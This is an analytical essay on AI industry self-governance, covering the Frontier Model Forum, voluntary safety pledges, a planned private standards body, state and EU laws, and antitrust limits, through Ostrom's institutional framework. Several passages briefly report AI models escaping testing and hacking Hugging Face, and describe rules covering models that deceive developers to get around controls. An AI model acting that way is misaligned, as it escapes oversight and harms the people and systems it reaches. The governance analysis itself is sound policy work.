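Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In a joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they described it as an industry body that would advance safety research and technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum planned a charter, a working group and an executive board to lead it, and an advisory board to help guide its strategy, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* reports that new members have to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects. Since the Forum defines "frontier model" itself, its existing members control who can join, which is the right of exclusion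 in Schlager and Ostrom's list.

The Frontier Model Forum therefore has constitutional rules and a body that makes decisions under them, but those decisions mostly concern the Forum's own work. It describes its mandates as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies, governments and others share information. None of these mandates lets it make a member run a test or delay a release, so a developer could help write a recommendation on testing and then ignore it.

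The Forum came closest to a joint operational rule in 2025, when its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement governs what the companies tell one another, but each company still decides how to train its models.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories were a wider group than the Forum's members and included developers from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

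The promise to publish had considerable effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and METR soon counted twelve companies that had one. This promise worked better than vaguer ones, probably because anyone could see on the due date who had published.

The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and one could argue that it also broke the commitment it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could answer that it still sets thresholds and decides what risk is acceptable. The signatories never created a body that could settle this dispute.

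Outsiders have the same difficulty. In 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety testing. They made the accusation in an open letter because they had nowhere to file a complaint. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

Developers continue to sign such documents. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026), LaCasse reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British–American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. A company can sign the Seoul commitments and these principles without gaining any say over what the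 other signatories do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and some reports list SpaceX instead. Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

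Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
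3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

These are mostly operational rules about monitoring. The board committee oversees how well the controls work, but the accord gives it no particular role in setting the company's thresholds or deciding who may change them. A developer could comply fully and still leave the same executives in control of its safety framework.

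The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar this makes it a norm, which has a "should" but no "or else" (a sanction for breaking it). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The part of the accord closest to a constitution in Ostrom's sense is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Published accounts mention no voting rule for these meetings and no way for another company to join.

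The meetings have produced something, however. The September text had no dates. On December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
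| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Agreeing on this timetable was a collective choice, and it took the parties only about two months. If the same people keep meeting and treating the results as settled, the meetings could become a working arena even without a charter, as Alanya's did. For now, each company can in effect veto its own duties, because the pledges are voluntary and it may decline the next one.

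The timetable also leaves the content of the rules to each developer. All six companies could meet the end-of-January deadline with different minimum standards. One might require a pause when a model escapes its test environment, and another might require only a report. Deadlines for hiring and announcements are easy to check, so public pressure may enforce them fairly well, as it did after Seoul. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

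Opinions differ on whether this is a good start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees it as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions in private meetings, without political accountability. The two are partly judging different things, since six companies can agree on sensible controls, as Londono hopes, through a process that gives the public no say.

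### From a federal regulator to a private one

In the summer of 2026, it seemed possible that the government would help create a proper rule-making body. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, as an alternative to a new federal agency, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order.

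The plan stalled, and one account attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) noted that Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives may have helped persuade officials not to back the order.

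According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three were already talking, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before Dario Amodei's public call in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

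### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its main tasks would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also work out what the developers' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice.

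That last task would fill the gap that the Seoul signatories left. When a company has promised to keep a risk tolerable, someone else could decide what "tolerable" means. SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. These are collective choices, and a body that made them regularly would give its members a level of rule-making that their other arrangements mostly lack.

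SAFA was still a plan in the most detailed reports, which date from late September. 李 describes a working group that was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job but had not formally contacted some of the others. The reports do not name a board of directors or explain who would appoint one.

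Two possible scientific advisers already have roles elsewhere. Beth Barnes runs METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports and might one day need SAFA to certify it as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. Most people who know the subject as well as they do have ties to a developer or its evaluators, so SAFA would need a rule on when an adviser must stay out of a decision.

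Membership was undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be evaluated in the first round, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

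The reports do not cover funding or votes, though both matter. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, the three founders could outvote two newcomers on everything. If votes followed financial contributions, the richest company might need only one ally. If every member had to agree, no standard could be stricter than the least willing member would accept. The founders will have to choose among rules like these, a constitutional choice in Ostrom's terms, before SAFA can adopt its first standard.

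SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown, and they would be limited without government backing. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker who resigns over a penalty can't keep dealing with the public. A developer, however, could leave a private authority at any time. If membership were worth $20 million a year to a company through its customers' trust, the company might pay a $5 million fine but would probably leave over a $50 million one. The penalty SAFA can impose is limited by the value of membership, which would rise if large customers or insurers bought only from members.

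### The problem of supply

The three companies could have waited for somebody else to set up an authority. Ostrom calls this difficulty the problem of supply, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Bates. Bates argued that a set of rules is itself a shared benefit. People gain from it whether or not they helped to create it, so each would rather leave the work to others. Creating the rules therefore poses the same dilemma that the rules are meant to solve. Bates was answering theorists who had explained institutions by their benefits, reasoning that people who are all worse off without rules have a reason to create some.

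An invented example shows how this works. Six firms would each gain 5 from a rule-making body that costs 12 to build. The body is clearly worth having, since the total gain is 30. But a firm that builds it alone pays 12 for a benefit of 5 and loses 7. If *k* firms share the cost equally, each of them ends up with

5 − 12/*k*.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that waits |
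|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | – |

Three firms are enough, and none of them would leave, because the other two would then give up and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. A group of four is less stable. Each member gets 2, but if one left, the other three would carry on and the firm that left would get 5 without contributing. Nobody building anything is also a stable outcome, since no firm wants to start alone. Even when three firms are willing in principle, each would prefer to be one of the three that wait.

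The example assumes that the body is equally useful however many firms follow its rules, which is doubtful for AI because a careful group gains less when its rivals carry on as before. Suppose instead that only the firms that pay follow the rules, and each gets a benefit of 5 × *k*/6. Three payers would then each get 2.5 and pay 4. With four, each would get about 3.3, slightly more than the cost of 3, so three founders would need to recruit at least one more firm to make the body worth building.

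Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a standards body in the summer of 2026. Free riding alone does not explain this, because a firm that only wanted to save money would be glad to see others build one. Their opposition better fits Bates's second point, that people who would all gain from having some rules may still fail to agree on any, because different rules favor different people. A developer of open models could reasonably fear standards written by companies that keep their models closed.

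Ostrom thought that people can overcome the problem of supplying new rules in small steps. Her main example is water users who pumped from the same underground basins near Los Angeles. They began with a voluntary association that gathered facts and gave them a place to talk. Later they negotiated limits on how much each could pump, and then created public districts that could tax pumping. The early steps took little effort and produced benefits of their own, which made the next ones easier.

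The Forum, its agreement to share information, the accord and SAFA look like a similar sequence. But public authorities helped the water users throughout. State agencies and courts paid part of the cost of finding out how much water there was, and a court could bind pumpers who refused to settle. AI developers have had less help. The three largest labs first wanted federal oversight, while the White House wanted them to agree first, so for a while each side waited for the other. An insider quoted in 李's report, who had worked with the Forum, was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding an organization, which may not solve the problem.

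### Cohere's objection

Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the Seoul commitments, has objected that the largest American labs are forming a "cartel", a group of rivals that agree to limit competition among themselves or keep others out. The economic worry makes sense whether or not competition law would allow such a body.

Complying with a standard often costs a large company about as much as a small one. If certifying a model cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. The founders could write a sincere safety standard and still drive a small competitor out of the market. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could similarly become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little part in setting standards.

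The supply problem makes this objection harder to dismiss. In the example, three founders gain only 1 each while the firms that wait gain 5. If the founders write the rules to suit themselves, and this adds 3 to each founder's gain and takes 3 from each outsider's, a founder gets 4 and an outsider gets 2, so nobody wants to wait. Influence over the rules can therefore persuade companies to pay for a rule-making body, but Cohere has reason to fear that same influence.

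Supporters of the plan reasonably reply that the companies with the most capable models should start, because they create most of the danger and know most about it. If the standards apply only above a capability threshold, developers below it would not have to meet them and the founders' own models would be tested first, so the group would not look much like a cartel. Waiting for every developer in the world to agree would also be a mistake, since the least careful ones could then delay the standards forever.

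These replies justify having standards and letting three companies begin, but they do much less to justify letting the same three keep control. A developer below the threshold today may cross it next year and then have to follow rules it had no part in making. The founders could answer much of the objection by reserving votes for other developers, publishing drafts for comment and letting companies appeal decisions. If they refuse to do any of this, the word Cohere used will look more accurate.

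Developers left out of one rule-making body can also form another. By August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Competing bodies would give smaller companies more say in the rules, but developers could then choose the easiest standard.

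Giving Cohere a vote would still leave the public without one. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. A larger group of developers could easily ignore both majorities.

### Who picks the auditor

Critics also object that, under the December timetable, each of the six companies chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

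Choice alone can weaken an audit without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer's controls are borderline, so that each of three competent auditors has a 50% chance of approving them. An auditor picked at random would approve them half the time. A developer that could sound out all three before hiring one would find at least one willing to approve with a probability of

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

In practice, auditors would tend to agree with one another, so the advantage would be smaller. But the developer would still do better by choosing, and outsiders would see only the favorable report.

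Some existing arrangements reduce the problem. Under the accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the board, which may care more than the executives do about hearing bad news. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. SAFA's plan to set qualifications would keep out incompetent auditors, though a developer could still pick the most lenient of the qualified ones.

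A stronger rule would have SAFA assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, so that no developer could reward or punish its own auditor. The members would still control the fund together and could cut it if they all preferred lenient audits. To prevent that, the founders could fix the auditors' funding for several years at a time, or require approval from people outside the industry for any cut.

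## What law lets developers decide, alone or together

A joint rule on tests or auditors is of little use if a court can strike it down. Ostrom's seventh design principle protects users' right to devise their own institutions. For AI developers, that right depends on several bodies of law. Some statutes require each company to write its own safety rules, while antitrust law limits the rules it may write with competitors.

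### State laws that enforce a developer's own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The compute figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold, though neither stage does alone.

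California's SB 53, as enacted, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and updates the framework. California does not set the thresholds or choose the tests.

In Ostrom's terms, the state leaves the power to make operational rules with the developer and adds an "or else". A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty can turn a company's promise from a norm into a rule. Monitoring is the weak point, because the Act doesn't assign any agency to inspect developers. It relies partly on employees who manage catastrophic risks, and it protects them if they report a violation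 to the attorney general.

The $1 million fine is also too small to affect a developer's decision much when following a rule would cost $300 million in delay, as in the earlier example. And the developer can amend the rule, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Publicity probably restrains developers more than the fine does.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Anthropic's trouble with fixed test intervals supports that view. But transparency lets the public read a developer's threshold without giving anyone outside the company a say in it.

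Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents. The Act's penalty clause names only large developers, so for smaller ones these duties are closer to norms than to rules.

The definition of a critical safety incident determines what a developer must report within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack.

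After OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI could have tightened its own framework immediately, but it needed the legislature to make other developers do the same.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs.

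That office can adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. New York therefore has a standing body that can make disclosure rules, though it cannot change the compute threshold. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

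New York has already amended its law once, before any developer had to comply with it. The governor signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels.

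### The European Union's threshold and code

The EU's AI Act regulates the substance of safety more directly. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

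Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe up to €600 million. A penalty of that size could outweigh the gain from releasing a model early, while a $1 million penalty rarely would.

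A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. This gave affected people a say, as Ostrom's third principle recommends, but the experts controlled the text. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies.

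EU law determines which models need close attention, but under the code each signatory writes a safety framework and defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. European officials can challenge those criteria, whereas officials in California cannot.

| Law or program | What triggers the duties | Who can change the trigger | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | $1 million per violation | In force |
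| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The state legislature, with advice from the new office | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A presumption at 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties and power to fine in force |
| US federal testing | A classified threshold for cyber abilities | Federal officials | None | Voluntary |

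No developer can change any of these triggers alone, unlike its own capability thresholds. But a compute threshold measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. Better training methods could make a model below the threshold dangerous, and a legislature may take a year to respond. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Those considerations favor simple measures such as compute, even where a capability test would measure the danger better.

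Officials also shape these laws by interpreting them. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects across the United States and abroad.

### Testing by the federal government

The US government can also test models before release, but only if developers let it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, leads the evaluations.

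An executive order of June 2 called for a broader voluntary framework, which the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) summarizes press reports of its terms. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before public release. They accept requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and receive protection for their intellectual property. A classified process assesses advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which the framework covers a model.

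The government sets the threshold, although Goryachev thinks the companies also negotiated "a hand in setting" it. Crossing the threshold does not oblige anyone to do anything. Each developer still decides whether to submit a model and when the 30 days begin.

A public threshold for hacking ability could help attackers choose a model, so officials have a good reason to classify it. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials have applied a secret threshold consistently or loosened it for a favored company.

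OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes mandatory federal tests for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate these models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Each company would still decide whether to release its models, although the blueprint argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

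### Which government gets to decide

The dispute between federal and state authorities belongs to Ostrom's constitutional level. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states.

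OpenAI's blueprint supports a version of the second course, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, then bar states from regulating the same risks. A single law would spare developers from complying with dozens of slightly different ones, but it would also remove the states' power to respond when that law proved inadequate. OpenAI's request to California in August, after the Hugging Face hack, shows why that power can be useful. If Congress had already adopted the June blueprint, California might have had no authority to do what OpenAI asked.

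Although California wants freedom from Washington to set its own rules, SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it and bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on developers' catastrophic risks. California and New York also allow some nesting, as Ostrom's eighth principle recommends. Their agencies may accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least equivalent, though New York also requires copies of the reports.

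### What rivals may agree on

State safety laws leave a developer free to decide many things alone, but antitrust law restricts what it can decide with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

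The table below applies these principles to AI developers. The details of an agreement could change the answers in it, and courts have little experience with AI safety.

| What the developers do | Antitrust position |
|---|---|
| Each sets its own threshold or pauses on its own decision | Allowed, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for a binding rule | Generally protected, even if the rule would help them |
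| They share information about attacks and testing methods | Usually defensible if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They write a common test or threshold that companies may choose to use | Usually defensible if the process is open and the standard is sound |
| They agree not to release models that fail the test | Risky, because the agreement limits what customers can buy |
| They agree to slow or pause training | Very risky, because it restricts competition directly |

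An agreement among developers to slow down may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a stronger defense if they could show that a common test improves competition, for instance by helping customers compare products.

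Courts have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. Such an agreement can harm the public as easily as help it, and a court may find it hard to tell which. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

Alanya's rotation assigned fishing spots without setting a price for the fish. A joint pause, by contrast, would change what paying customers could buy, and some have already sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports on a September 2026 lawsuit alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The allegation does not prove that an agreement existed. Still, successful private plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses,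 so even a weak case may discourage companies from talking to each other.

### The request for an exemption

OpenAI's blueprint asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had gone much further, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

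Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can be consistent, since a developer might want public rules and still need permission to coordinate until those rules exist. But the exemption could outlast the emergency, and companies protected by it would have less reason to want public rules.

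Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Opponents included Hanley and Rao, who called the companies' request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether the government should offer an exemption or guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought a standard-setting organization could work within existing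 law.

The experts suggested two existing procedures. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Either would help with a common test, but a private customer could still sue.

Congress has also given limited antitrust protection to joint research and to organizations that develop standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge their covered activities by the rule of reason, and those that notify the agencies face actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act could help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI with its work on tests, but it would do less for the companies, because a standards organization's protection does not extend to its participants. The Act also excludes many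 restrictions on research that members conduct outside their joint venture, so it is poorly suited to protecting an agreement to pause.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for sharing information and designing tests. It is least certain for decisions about whether to stop and for how long, which would matter most in a race.

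### Can a private body hold public power?

Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by giving a private body legal authority over developers, but the US Constitution limits how it may do this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to giving some companies power over competitors whose interests might differ from theirs.

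Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a different arrangement, in which coal producers could propose minimum prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. By this standard, a law that let the three largest AI developers bind Cohere would be vulnerable to challenge, while a law that let them draft rules for an agency to approve would be much safer.

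In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision. An AI authority modeled on FINRA might likewise need an agency's review before it could shut a developer out of the market.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examined such a body in August 2026, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He sees a serious case for delegating substantial authority to private experts, because the government knows less about AI than the labs do, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. But he considers this case incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces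 constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

Agency review makes a private rule-maker easier to defend in court, but an agency without the expertise to review technical rules may approve whatever the private body sends. The arrangement would then meet the legal requirements but leave the developers in control. A purely voluntary authority would not need delegated power, but its members could leave, and it would still be exposed to antitrust claims.

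Stock exchanges already use the safer arrangement. They write rules for the companies they list and file rule changes with the SEC. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), for example, filed a proposed change in 2019, which the SEC (2019) published for comment. LTSE's *Listing Standards* notes that the SEC approved the exchange's existing principles.

On December 1, 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced proposed AI safety standards. They would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). If the SEC approves them, a private body will have made AI safety rules with legal backing. But a company can choose another exchange, as Anthropic did when it listed on Nasdaq. The standards would mainly bind companies that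 want to show their commitment to safety, unless investors or larger exchanges demand the same.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes legislation that would give public authorities more direct power. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

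| Decision | Who decides now in the US | OpenAI's June blueprint | Amodei's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders test a model | The developer | The law, for the most capable models | The law |
| Whether a risky training run may continue | The developer | The developer | The government could block it |
| When a much stronger model may help build its successor | The developer | The developer, with outside assessments | The law would set a minimum wait |

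The last two changes are the largest. Developers now treat training and internal use as their own operational decisions, and most existing American rules deal with what they must publish or report. Under Amodei's plan, the government could make an operational decision about a particular run, and lawmakers would set an operational rule for using models internally. Someone would also have to make collective choices about how to interpret "risky" and "much stronger".

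The wait could slow development substantially. Suppose a developer produces a new model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 180 days, reducing the pace from about three models a year to two. A 90-day wait would reduce it to about 1.7. The slowdown would be smaller if engineers could do useful work on the successor without the new model.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. His concern is reasonable for parts of the plan, because large developers can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. Large developers would also probably supply much of the expertise that regulators used.

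The charge applies less well to the wait and the power to block training, because both would first restrict whoever had the strongest models, which includes Anthropic. A leading company could still benefit if the wait also held back its closest rivals, or if officials defined "much stronger" in a way that covered a competitor's model but not its own. Congress could reduce that danger by having an agency set the definitions in public and excluding developers' current employees from the decision.

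## How developers differ from village users

Lawmakers who leave decisions to AI developers, individually or as a group, rely on those companies to govern themselves. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that some groups can govern themselves, but her groups were mostly fishers, herders and water users. Whether her work also applies to rival companies depends on which of two claims one means.

Researchers can use Ostrom's distinction between operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules to classify decisions among AI companies. They can also use her eight design principles to predict success, on the claim that a group of companies is more likely to succeed if its arrangements follow them. Most of the differences between developers and villagers don't affect the classification, but they make the prediction less reliable.

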